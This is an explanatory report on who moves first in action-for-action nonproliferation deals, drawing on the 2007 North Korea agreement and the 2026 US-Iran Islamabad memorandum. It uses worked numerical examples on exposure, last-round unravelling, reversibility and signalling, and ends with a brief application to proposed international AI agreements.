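# Who moves first: sequencing benefits and restraint in nonproliferation deals and staged AI agreements

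## What an action-for-action deal is

In an action-for-action deal, one side provides benefits and the other limits or gives up a weapons programme, with each taking steps in response to the other's. Governments use this method when neither side trusts the other and no court can enforce the bargain. In the US State Department's *Joint Statement of the Fourth Round of the Six-Party Talks* (2005), six governments agreed to address North Korea's nuclear programme by "commitment for commitment, action for action".

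Suppose a state runs a reactor that makes plutonium for bombs, and other states offer it oil to close the reactor. Each side wants the other to act first. North Korea and five other governments (China, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States) were in roughly this position when they reached an agreement on 13 February 2007 (full text in Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, *Initial Actions for the Implementation of the Joint Statement*, 2007). North Korea would shut down and seal its nuclear facility at Yongbyon, and a first shipment of 50,000 tons of heavy fuel oil would begin. The six governments agreed to take both steps "in parallel" within 60 days, but did not specify whether the reactor had to stop before the oil arrived. The total could rise to the equivalent of a million tons over that phase and the next, in which North Korea was to declare all its nuclear programmes and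 disable its existing facilities.

The 60 days ran out with the reactor still on and no oil delivered, because a financial dispute between Washington and Pyongyang had delayed both steps. In early July, The Washington Times (2007) reported that North Korea's foreign ministry was considering a shutdown as soon as a tenth of the 50,000 tons arrived. South Korea sent 6,200 tons, about an eighth. The tanker docked on 14 July, according to The Korea Times (2007), with the rest of the 50,000 tons due in instalments by 1 August, and North Korea closed Yongbyon that month. The oil did go first, but the shipment was small enough that if North Korea had taken it and kept the reactor running, the other side would have lost well under one per cent of the million tons on offer.

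### The terms

The *provider* in such a deal is the state or group that offers benefits in return for restraint. In 2007 it was the five governments negotiating with North Korea. The *recipient*, here North Korea, is the state that receives the benefits and limits or gives up a capability. The benefits are called *inducements*, and they include relief from sanctions. The fuel and the US promise to begin taking North Korea off its list of state sponsors of terrorism were therefore both inducements.

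*Restraint* is a step that limits, freezes, disables or removes a dangerous capability. These steps differ greatly, and sealing Yongbyon was a mild one. *Six-Party Talks Produce Action Plan on North Korean Nuclear Disarmament*, a legal analysis from the American Society of International Law, explains that the February plan at first obliged North Korea only to freeze its plutonium programme and left abandonment for later. *Verification* means establishing whether a party has really taken its step. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, did this at Yongbyon. Its director-general said on 18 July that the work was going smoothly, according to the Arms Control Association's *NK Shuts Down Reactor; Talks Progress*.

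The remaining terms describe the timing of the steps. *Front-loading* means delivering most of the benefits before most of the restraint. The five governments would have front-loaded the deal if they had shipped the whole million tons of oil before North Korea disabled anything. *Back-loading* means holding most of the benefits until most of the restraint is complete, so North Korea would have had to disable its facilities before receiving its oil. *Action for action* divides the exchange into steps. The July exchange, in which North Korea received some oil for a shutdown with more oil to follow, is a small example. *Escrow* means placing a benefit with a third party that releases it when an agreed condition is met. The five governments would have used escrow if they had paid the price of the oil into an account at a neutral bank, with orders to pay the shipper once the IAEA confirmed the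 seals at Yongbyon.

### What contracts have and rival states lack

People who do not trust each other trade all the time, and the question of who acts first rarely stops them. A house buyer pays a deposit, which she forfeits if she walks away. A lawyer or escrow agent holds the rest of the price until the title changes hands, so neither side has to hand over the house or the money and trust the other to follow through. If either defaults, a court can award the other damages and have property seized to pay them. In foreign trade, an exporter who knows nothing about a customer can ask for a letter of credit, which commits the customer's bank to pay once the exporter presents documents proving shipment, so the exporter relies on the bank's credit and very little on the customer's honesty.

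Little of this applies to a nuclear deal. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. If the loser ignores a judgment, the winner can turn to the UN Security Council, where each of the five permanent members holds a veto. Three of the five took part in the North Korean talks. Money damages would in any case be a poor remedy for a state that was attacked after scrapping its weapons.

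Deposits and banks raise a different problem because the parties must find someone to hold the stake. A bank has to operate in some country and obey its laws, and in sanctions cases the provider often already has some control over the account. For instance, billions of dollars of Iranian money are frozen abroad, and their release has become one of the inducements in talks between Washington and Tehran.

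Action-for-action deals mostly lack an outside body to judge violations and enforce the terms, though negotiators do try to build substitutes. NDTV Profit's *Uranium Stockpile Transfer, Strait Of Hormuz Reopening* summarises a draft US-Iran framework of October 2026 that the broadcaster Al Arabiya reported. The framework would have tied each side's concessions to independently verified steps by the other, with China as a possible guarantor and a panel of mediators and guarantor states to handle alleged violations. The panel could have helped settle disputes over compliance, but nobody could have ordered a guarantor state to enforce the deal if it decided that doing so wasn't worth the trouble.

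### Size, conditions and order

People arguing about these deals tend to confuse the size of the benefits, the conditions attached to them, and the order in which things happen. If a provider has offered a million tons of oil in return for a disabled reactor, it can change the size by offering half a million tons instead, or change the conditions by also demanding a full list of nuclear sites. It can also keep both the same and decide only whether the oil comes before the disablement, after it, or in portions alongside it. Sequencing is this last choice. Size and conditions affect how much the order matters, since a party risks little by providing a small benefit first, but two deals with the same benefits and conditions can still expose the parties to very different losses depending on the order.

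Conditions and order are the hardest to tell apart, because a condition often sounds as if it sets the timing. In the *U.S. State Department Statement on the Second Phase Actions*, which concerns a further North Korean agreement of October 2007, the department made its action on the terrorism list depend on North Korea's declaration and disablement. This condition specifies what North Korea must do to get the benefit and, in this case, also requires it to act first. But a provider can attach the same condition to a benefit it has already delivered, and take the benefit back or withhold the next one if the recipient fails to act, which shifts the risk from the recipient to the provider.

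The order of promises can also differ from the order of deliveries. Before a round of the North Korean talks in November 2005, Snyder, Cossa and Glosserman (2005) suggested in *Six-Party Talks* that the provider's side first announce a resumption of energy supplies, but hold back deliveries until North Korea froze its production of nuclear material. The provider would make the first promise, but the recipient would be the first to risk losing something, though it could presumably restart production if the fuel did not arrive.

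The memorandum that the United States and Iran concluded in June 2026, during a war that had begun in February, shows how easily the three get mixed up. Days before the signing, reports circulated that Iran would receive $1 billion, $6 billion or $12 billion when it signed. A senior US official denied all of them. IANS's *Iran gets no sanctions relief until it complies* (2026) quotes the official as saying that Iran would get something if it turned over its nuclear material and something else if it dismantled its facilities. The official was describing conditions, which implied that Iran would have to act first.

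The terms that emerged the following week had a different order, at least for oil. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026) described a draft under which Iran would at minimum dilute its enriched uranium and Washington would waive sanctions without permanently ending them. A hostile opinion article, Hindustan Times' *What Iran Gets From Its U.S. Deal, Even if It Gives Nothing*, quotes the tenth point of the memorandum, under which the US Treasury would issue waivers for Iranian oil exports "immediately after the signing". It values those exports at billions of dollars a month and criticizes the deal for letting the money flow before Iran had made any serious nuclear concession.

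The oil clause was front-loaded relative to Iran's nuclear commitments. But AP's *Interim US-Iran Deal Leaves Tehran’s Nuclear Future Unresolved* (2026) reports that Iran was also to take immediate steps to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, which it had closed to oil shipping. The deal looks like a step-for-step exchange if the strait counts as Iran's side of the bargain, but like payment in advance if only uranium counts. The largest items, the end of all sanctions and a $300 billion reconstruction fund, were to wait for a final deal. Even when most of a package's dollar value comes last, the first part can still be large enough to matter.

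### The two fears

The provider fears that it will ship the oil or lift the sanctions and the recipient will keep its programme anyway. Joshua Nezam, writing in The Diplomat in 2018, called this "the sequencing problem". American negotiators, Nezam wrote, feared that if they relaxed sanctions and normalised relations with North Korea without matching steps towards disarmament, they would lose the pressure that gave it a reason to disarm and gradually come to accept it as a nuclear power. Delay can do similar damage even if the provider has given nothing. Snyder and colleagues noted that some in Washington suspected North Korea of using the talks to gain time for its nuclear work, and they thought that only an irreversible step would persuade Americans who remembered the failure of the 1994 Agreed Framework.

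The recipient fears that once it disarms, the provider will withhold the promised benefits or attack. An attack would be worse, and the recipient's own restraint may make it possible. Nezam's examples are Libya, which gave up its nuclear programme and later saw its ruler fall, and Ukraine, which gave up the warheads on its soil and was later invaded by Russia. (Nezam loosely describes a US-led invasion of Libya; the foreign intervention of 2011 was an air campaign in support of rebels.) Neither case proves that disarmament brought on the attack, but a government that finds the possibility believable may still be unwilling to go first.

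Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, voiced the same fear in November 2026. He asked what purpose an agreement would serve if the other side broke it within two months and the war started again, and pointed out that fighting had resumed 15 days after the June ceasefire agreement (NDTV Profit, *Iran's Foreign Minister Araghchi Outlines US Deal Terms, Dismisses Any Agreement*). The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026) attributes the June memorandum's quick collapse to conflicting positions on the Strait of Hormuz. The episode is therefore weak evidence about whether early oil relief would have led to nuclear restraint, since the deal failed over a different issue before that could be tested.

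Both fears differ from a house buyer's because carrying out a step in the deal changes the balance of power. A recipient that disables its reactor has less to bargain with afterwards. A provider that releases money may be funding the forces it wants to contain; the Hindustan Times article mentions reports that a commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guards wanted the unfrozen funds to be available for military spending. Whoever goes first therefore risks losing the value of its own step and is also less able to insist that the other side take its step.

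Each side proposes the order that suits it. Under the US official's version in June, Iran would act first and the United States would provide benefits in return. Al-Ahed News' *Araghchi* reports a later plan from Araghchi that reversed this order. The outlet has ties to Hezbollah and is useful here only for Iran's stated position. On the first day, the United States would end hostilities, lift oil sanctions, release frozen assets and call off its naval blockade. On the second, Iran would reopen the strait, and talks would begin on everything else, including the nuclear programme. An earlier draft had spread this over seven days, and Araghchi said that he would accept two hours. Shortening the timetable is a real concession because it reduces the time between US relief and Iran's first step. But Washington would still go first, and the nuclear steps would still come after the relief.

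### Why the question has come up for AI

Some researchers now propose a similar trade for artificial intelligence, in which states would get access to the technology in return for accepting limits on developing the most advanced systems. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals published since 2023 and recommends a treaty under which any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power would face audits, and government safety institutes could have its development paused if they judged the risk unacceptable. Among the incentives for joining, the paper lists sharing AI resources and technology with states that are not at the forefront of the field. It leaves open whether a state would receive the technology before or after accepting the limits. A state that received it first might keep it and carry on training large models,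 while a state that accepted the limits first might never receive it.

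## How the order of steps divides the risk of being cheated

An example with invented numbers shows how much each side could lose under each order of steps if the other defaults. Suppose the provider gives up 60 to supply benefits worth 100 to the recipient. The recipient gives up 60, in weapons and bargaining power, through restraint worth 100 to the provider. If both sides perform in full, each gains 40. The example ignores discounting, so a benefit next year counts as much as the same benefit today.

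A party's *exposure* at a given moment is its net loss if the other side stops performing then. It equals what the party has lost by handing things over minus the value of everything it has received, or zero if the party is ahead.

If the provider delivers all the benefits first, its exposure reaches 60 and the recipient's stays at zero. If the recipient completes all its restraint first, the figures swap.

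Now suppose the two sides split the exchange into ten equal rounds, and the provider goes first in each. In every round the provider gives up 6 in benefits, and the recipient responds with a tenth of the restraint. If the recipient takes the first delivery and stops, the provider has lost 6. If it stops after the second delivery, the provider has given up 12 but received restraint worth 10, so it has lost 2. From the third delivery on, the provider is ahead even if the recipient cheats, since by then it has given up 18 and received 20. Its largest exposure is therefore 6, a tenth of what it risked by delivering everything at once. The recipient always receives benefits before it provides restraint, so its exposure stays at zero.

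A provider with less at risk also needs less trust. Despotovic and Aberer, in *Trust-Aware Delivery of Composite Goods*, study trade between strangers online, where each party estimates how likely the other is to be honest and sets the lowest expected gain it will accept. We can apply this to a provider that will take any deal on which it does not expect to lose. If it must deliver everything first, it would gain 40 from an honest recipient and lose 60 to a dishonest one, so it needs to think the recipient is at least 60 per cent likely to be honest. With ten rounds it can lose no more than 6, so a likelihood of about 13 per cent is enough.

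### The last round

In a ten-round deal, the recipient has reason to default in either of the last two rounds. After each payment, it can save 6 by skipping its step, but it then forfeits the later rounds. Each of those would have brought it a gain of 4, from benefits worth 10 and restraint costing 6. With two rounds still to come, it would forfeit 8 to save 6, so it performs. With one to come it would forfeit only 4, and with none it would forfeit nothing, so it defaults in both cases.

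A provider that can work this out will not make the last two payments. The eighth round then becomes the last, so the recipient has no reason to perform in it either. The provider therefore stops before the eighth payment, which makes the seventh round the last, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. No round takes place, although both sides would have gained 40 from completing all ten.

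Economists know this argument from a puzzle about a chain store that faces a series of rivals, each deciding whether to enter one of its markets. The store would like to fight early entrants to scare off later ones. *Reputation and Repeated Games*, a textbook chapter, starts from the last market, where the store gains nothing by fighting because no rivals are left to scare off. Everyone knows this, so fighting in the next-to-last market cannot scare off the last rival, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier market.

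The same weakness appears when the parties can choose steps of any size. Computer scientists have studied exchange without enforcement since at least 1995, when Sandholm and Lesser published *Equilibrium Analysis of the Possibilities of Unenforced Exchange in Multiagent Systems*. Despotovic and Aberer, building on earlier work, call a sequence safe if at every point each party gains more by going on than by leaving at once. In the example, the provider could safely hand over up to 40 per cent of the benefits before any restraint, because the recipient would still have benefits worth 60 to come and restraint costing 60 to perform. Once the recipient has done half of its restraint, the limit rises to 70 per cent of the benefits, and after nine tenths it rises to 94 per cent. The provider's permitted lead therefore shrinks from 40 percentage points to 20 and then to 4, and reaches zero at the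 end. Despotovic and Aberer point out that in an isolated exchange, whichever party owes the final delivery does better to walk away.

Real negotiators are unlikely to reason all the way back from round ten to round one, and small changes to the game can stop cooperation from unravelling. For these reasons, the political scientist Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, considers last-period effects of little practical importance. It may be enough, for instance, that the two sides do not share knowledge of when the last period will come. This is less reassuring for a disarmament deal with a published timetable than for an open-ended relationship, because the timetable shows both governments which benefit comes last.

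### What the recipient still stands to lose

The unravelling stops if the recipient has something to lose beyond the tenth round. *Continuing value* is what a party still expects from the deal and would lose by defaulting. In the early rounds, it comes from the rounds that remain. By the last round, it has to come from something else, such as trade that continues only while the recipient complies, or further agreements that the recipient would not get if it cheated.

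Suppose this outside value is at least 6. (At exactly 6 the recipient is indifferent, and the example assumes that it then performs.) In round ten, defaulting would save the recipient 6 but forfeit at least as much, so it takes its step. In round nine, defaulting would also forfeit the gain of 4 from round ten. The recipient has still more to lose in each earlier round, so it performs in all ten. The provider needs no such inducement, because it moves first in each round and gets restraint worth 10 for each payment of 6.

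If the provider goes first in a single exchange, the parties need an outside value of 60, because the recipient could gain that much by withholding all of its restraint. With *n* equal rounds, they need 60/*n*. Dividing the exchange into steps therefore reduces the outside value required, but some is always needed, however small the steps. Theories of gradual exchange deal with how far the exchange can be divided and whether the steps should be equal.

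The source of the value depends partly on how the deal is designed. A provider can hold payments back so that the recipient always has something to wait for. Ray (2002), in *The Time Structure of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, develops this idea for a principal who can commit to the current agreement and an agent who can renege. Outsiders can also add value. *(Im)possibility of Safe Exchange Mechanism Design* brings devices such as reputation and locking into one framework and finds that what is possible depends partly on whether the parties have a trusted third party.

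### A step that cannot be cut

Some restraint cannot be divided into small steps. Suppose that half of it is a single step, such as handing over a document that reveals every secret site, which leaves the recipient worse off by 30 and the provider better off by 50. Just before taking that step, the recipient can avoid the loss by refusing, so it must stand to forfeit at least 30 if it refuses. Dividing everything else into more rounds does not change that figure.

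The order of the steps determines where the 30 comes from. If the large step comes last, no rounds remain after it, so all 30 must come from beyond the exchange. If it comes first, the five small rounds still to come are worth 20 to the recipient, so only another 10 must come from beyond the exchange. But the provider delivers the benefit for each step just before the recipient takes it, so it would then have to deliver 30 before receiving anything.

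| Arrangement, with the provider opening each exchange | Provider's largest exposure | Outside value the recipient must stand to forfeit |
|---|---:|---:|
| One exchange | 60 | 60 |
| Ten equal rounds | 6 | 6 |
| Five small rounds, then the large step | 10 | 30 |
| The large step, then five small rounds | 30 | 10 |

Putting the large step first or last involves a tradeoff for the provider. Leaving it until the end protects the provider's money, because the provider has already received restraint worth 50 when it makes the final payment of 30. But it also gives the recipient its strongest reason to default on the large step. Putting the large step first makes default less tempting, but the provider loses more if the recipient defaults. The provider could instead pay for the large step only after the recipient has taken it, but then the recipient bears the risk that the provider won't pay.

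### Taking a step back

So far we have assumed that the provider cannot recover anything it hands over. *Reversibility* is how fully, quickly and easily a party can undo a step. If the provider can recover a share *r* of what it gave, its exposure under benefits first falls from 60 to 60(1 − *r*). Recovering half leaves an exposure of 30, and recovering nine tenths leaves 6, the same as dividing the exchange into ten rounds.

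Recovery can also deter the default. If the recipient loses the same share of the benefits' value, it saves 60 and loses 100*r* by cheating. Once *r* reaches 0.6, it gains nothing by cheating, even without any continuing value. This works only if taking the benefit back hurts the recipient. A government can reimpose sanctions, for example, but it cannot recover oil revenue that the other side has already spent.

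Dividing the exchange protects the provider less if the recipient can undo its steps. The figure of 6 for ten rounds applies only if completed steps can't be undone. Suppose the recipient can undo half of its restraint and regain half of what it gave up. If it defaults after the tenth payment, the provider has spent 60 and keeps restraint worth only 45, a loss of 15. The recipient saves 6 on the step it skipped and regains 27 from the nine it had taken, so the outside value needed to keep it from defaulting rises from 6 to 33. If it can undo everything, the provider's loss and the outside value needed both return to 60, and dividing the exchange gives no protection. A freeze that inspectors can watch but the recipient can lift in a week therefore gives a provider much less protection than the same number of rounds of dismantlement.

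### Haggling over the order

A long future seems to discourage cheating, since it gives a recipient more to lose, but Fearon argues that it also makes the deal harder to reach. Earlier theorists had mostly asked how states keep an agreement when each is tempted to cheat. Fearon points out that states must first choose one agreement out of many, and that they usually disagree about which.

His model puts the two problems in sequence. In the first phase, two states want different versions of a deal, and each holds out until one gives in, even though both are worse off without an agreement. In the second, they carry out the chosen version. Either can gain by cheating until the other detects it, after which both stop cooperating for good. Cooperation in this phase is easier to sustain when the states care more about the future, detect cheating sooner, gain less from it before then, and would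 lose more by having no deal.

Caring about the future has the opposite effect in the first phase. The winner of the standoff enjoys the better terms for a long time, and a patient state loses little by waiting another month. When the standoff is not settled at once, the expected delay is

*g* / [*d*(1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − *g*)]

where *g* is the gap between the two versions, *d* is the rate at which the states discount the future, and *c*₁ and *c*₂ are their costs per year of having no agreement. Fearon gives a case in which *g* is 1, both costs are 5 and the discount rate is 10 per cent. The expected delay is then a year, and the states settle within a year about 63 per cent of the time. Halve the discount rate to 5 per cent and the expected delay doubles to two years, while the chance of settling within one falls to about 39 per cent. These are the slowest outcomes that the model allows, and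 in others one side may concede at once.

Fearon was writing about the terms of agreements in general, and the order of steps is one of those terms. In the worked example, both sides gain 40 from a completed deal whichever goes first, so they would have no reason to dispute the order if neither feared a default or cared when its benefits arrived. But doubt about the other side makes going first worth less. Suppose the provider sees a 10 per cent chance that the recipient will take the benefits and stop. Going first is then worth 30 to the provider on average (nine tenths of 40, less a tenth of 60), while going second is worth 40. The recipient, with the same doubt about the provider, faces the same difference. Each side therefore has 10 at stake in the order, a quarter of its gain from a completed deal.

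With ten rounds, the provider loses less than 5 on average by opening each round instead of going second. A smaller gap between the versions means a shorter standoff in Fearon's model, so action for action should make agreement easier to reach as well as safer to keep. But ten rounds also give negotiators more terms to argue about. And if the two governments expect the first deal to set the pattern for later ones, winning the argument over order is worth more the longer the relationship lasts. A long future, which would give the recipient a reason to complete its last step, then also gives both sides a reason to refuse to go first.

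The evidence for a link between long horizons and slow bargaining is suggestive. Fearon's main case is the early Cold War. In June 1955, US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles argued in a memo that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely and that the United States should not give up its bargaining power for little in return. Fearon interprets this as a decision to accept an arms race in the hope of better terms. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, studying the same period, had concluded that most American officials preferred the race to any agreement they could conceivably reach, which would mean that there was no deal to delay.

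*Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) offers some broader support for Fearon's argument. It examined a random sample of international agreements and found that open-ended ones took twice as long to negotiate as those with a fixed end and other short-term agreements. However, states may reserve open-ended agreements for harder subjects, which could also explain the delay, and the finding concerns the length of a deal rather than the order of its steps.

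Long haggling over who goes first can suggest that both sides think the deal could hold, because states have little reason to bargain hard over a deal they expect to collapse. But governments also negotiate for show. Fearon notes that Dulles was more interested in using arms talks to win over public opinion than in reaching agreements.

### Where the example is too simple

The calculations assume that both sides know each other's costs and gains. But a recipient has good reason to hide its true costs, and those costs can change. Suppose a new threat on its border raises the cost of restraint to 90 in total, or 9 a round. The recipient still gains from the deal as a whole, but in the last round it now saves 9 by defaulting, so an outside value of 6 is no longer enough to deter it. Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, treats such shifts as a normal feature of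 cooperation. States may refuse to commit if they expect events to change what they get from an agreement, and a fixed end date can insure them against this. But an end date also reduces the future benefits that the recipient would lose by cheating, so a government that wants this insurance may have to accept a weaker incentive to comply in the last round.

Carrying out a deal can also change the values, because the provider may offer less to a recipient that has already disarmed. Fearon observes that threats to retaliate can fail when cooperating now changes later bargaining power. If the recipient expects its value from continuing to fall from 6 to 3, the parties would need twenty rounds instead of ten.

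The example also treats each tenth of the restraint as worth a tenth of the total. Despotovic and Aberer make a similar assumption for goods sold online, where ten songs are worth the sum of their separate values. The assumption fits weapons programmes less well. If a country has ten bombs and gives up nine, its neighbours may feel little safer. In the extreme case, where the restraint is worth nothing to the provider until the final step, each payment adds 6 to what the provider could lose, and none of the earlier steps reduces that amount. By the tenth payment it stands to lose 60, the same as if it had paid everything at the start.

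Negotiators also rarely know the probabilities used in these calculations. Nelson (2018), in *Arms Control as Uncertainty Management*, distinguishes risk, where the odds are known, from uncertainty, where they are not, and argues that arms control talks are much closer to uncertainty. Intelligence agencies estimate a rival's capabilities and intentions, but so much information is missing that it is hard to have much confidence in their estimates. The thresholds of a 13 or 60 per cent chance of honesty are therefore hard to apply, because a provider cannot know whether the actual chance is above or below them. The exposure figures are more reliable, because calculating what a provider would lose to a cheat does not require estimating how likely cheating is, although it does require judging what the restraint received so far is worth.

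So far, the provider has been able to see a default at once. Suppose instead that it notices a missed step only after making two more payments. A recipient that stops in the first round then collects three payments, and the provider loses 18 rather than 6. Near the end, the recipient can skip its last three steps and still collect every payment, so the outside value needed also rises to 18. Making the rounds smaller helps little if the payments come faster and the provider makes more of them before it notices, because the risk depends on the total it hands over between the default and its discovery.

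Cold War governments made the most progress on limits they could check. Fearon argues that the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty was appealing partly because each side could easily tell whether the other had resumed testing in the atmosphere, and could then do the same. Satellites later let governments bargain over missile deployments without inspectors on Soviet soil. Monitoring can also produce false alarms, which matter a great deal when a payment depends on a single finding, as with escrow.

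Finally, the example treats each state as a single actor. Nelson defends this simplification for organisations where a single interest drives decisions, but governments often contain several. The armed forces may bear most of the burden of restraint while the finance ministry gets the money, so that a deal worth 40 to the state is a loss to the people who must carry it out. A leader who expects an even chance of being out of office before the continuing value arrives may also count only half of it, and would need it to be 12 where the state as a whole needs 6. Fearon notes that ministries and interest groups have to agree on each new offer, so a leader who sees that a different order would suit both countries may still find it too difficult politically at home to propose one.

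## Benefits first

A provider that delivers its benefits first takes on nearly all the risk. In the worked example, it stood to lose 60 by delivering everything at once, while the recipient stood to lose nothing. The argument for accepting these terms is that the provider is richer and can bear a loss, that the recipient's restraint is harder to undo than the provider's benefits, and that an early benefit shows good faith.

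### The case for paying early

The example treated a loss of 60 as equally bad for both sides, but in real deals the two sides' losses are rarely equally serious. A large economy can absorb the loss of a few tankers of oil, while a small state that has scrapped its only deterrent may face an attack it can't resist if the provider then cancels the benefits. If one side has to take the risk, there is a good argument that it should be the side that could recover.

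A government's wealth is a poor guide to what it will risk, though. A president can lose an election over a payment that is a tiny share of the national budget, especially if the recipient spends the money on missiles.

The second premise is that the provider has less to lose by going first if it can take back part of what it gives and the recipient cannot undo its restraint. A government can cancel a sanctions waiver in a day, but a state that has diluted its enriched uranium has to enrich it again. Iran saw how fast relief can disappear in 2018, when the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal and restored sanctions.

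But the comparison is reversed if the benefit is cash, which the recipient can spend, and the restraint is a freeze, which the recipient can lift. The premise therefore supports delivering waivers and licences early, but not a lump sum.

### What a recipient can learn from an early benefit

The third premise is the most interesting because, if it holds, going first can remove some of the distrust that made the order matter. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), the political scientist Andrew Kydd worked out when this is possible. In his model, two states interact over two rounds, with part of the stakes in each. If its partner cooperates, a trustworthy state prefers to cooperate too, while an untrustworthy state prefers to exploit the partner.

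Cooperating in the first round is therefore a friendly gesture, but an untrustworthy state might also make it, to exploit its partner in the second round. The gesture is informative only if it requires giving up so much that an untrustworthy state would not make it. It must also be small enough for a trustworthy state to risk, since that state doesn't know whether its partner is trustworthy either.

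Suppose a recipient gives the provider a 40 per cent chance of being honest and expects any honest provider to offer an early benefit. If a hostile provider would certainly offer it too, the offer leaves the recipient's estimate at 40 per cent. The offer raises the estimate to 57 per cent if a hostile provider would make it half the time, and to 87 per cent if a hostile provider would make it only one time in ten.

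The worked example shows how large the early benefit would have to be. Suppose the provider sees an even chance that the recipient will respond with restraint rather than take the benefit and stop. An honest provider gains 40 if the recipient performs and loses the cost of the early benefit if it doesn't, so it will risk up to 40. A hostile provider plans to collect the recipient's first step and then give nothing more. If that step is a tenth of the restraint, worth 10, a hostile provider expects to gain 5 and won't spend more than that. An early benefit costing between 5 and 40 is therefore convincing, because only an honest provider would offer it.

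The result changes if the recipient is expected to respond with all of its restraint at once. A hostile provider then expects to gain 50, so it would match anything an honest provider is willing to risk. An early benefit can therefore earn enough trust for a modest first step, but not for complete disarmament.

The kind of benefit also affects how much the recipient learns about the provider's intentions. Kydd applied his theory to the end of the Cold War, when Mikhail Gorbachev cut Soviet forces in Europe without waiting for the West and let communist governments fall in Eastern Europe. Western leaders could learn a lot from this, because a Soviet leader who planned to expand would have needed those forces and allies. Oil and money are less informative because they cost an honest provider and a hostile one the same and leave the provider's air force intact. A recipient that mainly fears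 attack would learn more if the provider withdrew troops.

This puts the three premises partly at odds, because the features that make a benefit safe to give first also make it a weak sign of good faith. A hostile provider could also offer a benefit if it were rich enough to hardly notice the cost, or grant a waiver if it could cancel it the next week.

### Stalling and new demands

A recipient that already has its benefits can stall without openly breaking the deal. It can ask for another round of talks, dispute the wording of an inspection rule, or blame a delay on its parliament. The provider may suspect bad faith for months without being able to point to a default.

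A recipient gains even more from stalling when the benefit continues during the talks. If it can sell oil for as long as negotiations last, each extension brings in more money whether or not the two sides get closer to restraint. Ending the talks would cut off that income, so the recipient has a reason to prolong them. The provider can give the benefit an expiry date, but this works only if the provider is willing to let the benefit lapse, which might end negotiations it wants to continue.

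Giving benefits first may also invite new demands. A recipient rewarded for joining talks may ask for a second benefit in return for the step that the first was meant to secure, and other states with weapons programmes may learn to do the same. A provider might therefore give up one good deal to avoid a reputation for giving benefits first, just as the chain store in the previous section fought early rivals to deter later ones.

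This objection is partly about inducements in general, because a provider that delivers benefits only on completion also rewards a state for having had a programme. The order still matters, because a provider that delivers benefits late has something to withhold when the state makes the new demand.

In *Nuclear Bargaining*, a doctoral thesis at MIT, Reardon (2010) compared inducements with threats and sanctions in attempts to stop the nuclear programmes of North Korea, South Korea and Libya. He found that inducements succeeded in all three cases. Sanctions succeeded only in South Korea, a US ally, while threats and sanctions led to escalation in the other two countries. He credits inducements with, among other results, North Korea's suspension of its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in June 1993 and the Agreed Framework of 1994.

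Reardon's explanation is that both benefits and penalties work when they strengthen the domestic factions that favour compliance. This suggests another argument for front-loading, since early relief gives those factions something to show their opponents.

However, Reardon's main finding is about whether to offer benefits, and a provider could accept it and still insist on delivering them last. He also credits bargaining in sequence in the North Korean case, which is closer to action for action than to giving benefits first. All three governments accepted limits at some point, so we can't learn from these cases how often a provider delivers benefits and gets nothing in return. Reardon calls for a broader test.

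### The Islamabad memorandum

The Islamabad memorandum of June 2026 between the United States and Iran, named after the capital of Pakistan, which mediated, tested early benefits under harsh conditions. The two sides signed it twice, so reports disagree about the date. Vice President JD Vance and the speaker of Iran's parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, signed digitally on 14 June. Presidents Donald Trump and Masoud Pezeshkian signed on 17 June, according to a White House statement quoted in *Iran live updates* (Brennan, El-Bawab and Shalvey, 2026). A White House official said that Trump's signature brought the agreement into effect.

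Some outlets use a third date, 18 June. Dawn's *The ‘Islamabad MoU’ raising hopes for peace in Mideast* (2026) reports that the White House sent the text to Congress that day and that Vance counted the 60 days of negotiations from then.

NPR's *Read the full text of Trump's preliminary U.S.-Iran agreement* (2026) reproduces all 14 paragraphs of the agreement. The table sorts the main obligations by when each side had to perform them.

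| When | United States | Iran |
|---|---|---|
| At once | Stop fighting; start lifting its naval blockade; waive sanctions on Iranian oil exports; add no new sanctions or forces | Stop fighting; start letting commercial ships through the Strait of Hormuz; leave its nuclear programme as it was |
| Within 30 days | Finish lifting the blockade | Clear mines and restore commercial traffic |
| Within 60 days, unless both agree to extend | Negotiate a final deal; settle how a reconstruction plan of at least $300 billion would work | Negotiate a final deal; charge ships nothing for passage during this period |
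| Only in a final deal, or after it | End all sanctions on an agreed schedule; move its forces away from Iran within 30 days of the deal | Dispose of its enriched uranium, at minimum by diluting it in Iran under IAEA supervision; accept any limits on enrichment that the two sides agree |
| No clear date | Release frozen Iranian funds | |

The memorandum used different sequences for different exchanges. The two sides were to reopen the strait and lift the blockade over the same 30 days, and the text seems to have linked the pace of one to the other. Ending sanctions and disposing of the uranium were also to follow a shared schedule, but only after a final deal. The oil waivers, by contrast, came before any nuclear step other than leaving the programme unchanged. Deccan Chronicle's *Araghchi Says Draft US Deal Covers Hormuz, Lebanon Conflict* (2026) reports Araghchi saying before the signing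 that the agreement had two stages and left the nuclear issue for the second.

The US Treasury issued the oil waiver on 22 June, five days after the presidents signed. The Tribune's *Tehran gets temporary relief as US waives sanctions on Iranian oil* (2026) calls it the first major sanctions relief for Iran since 2018. The waiver allowed the production, sale and shipping of Iranian oil until 21 August and let buyers pay in dollars.

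The memorandum promised the waiver immediately on signing, but the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, presented it as part of an exchange. He said Iran had committed to free transit through the strait and would admit IAEA inspectors. Al-Ahed News' *US Grants 60-Day Waiver for Iranian Oil Exports Under Islamabad-Mediated Understanding* quotes his statement and an Iranian spokesman's remark that future talks would follow the principle of "commitment for commitment". Both governments therefore claimed to be trading step for step, but they could still disagree about which of them had to act next.

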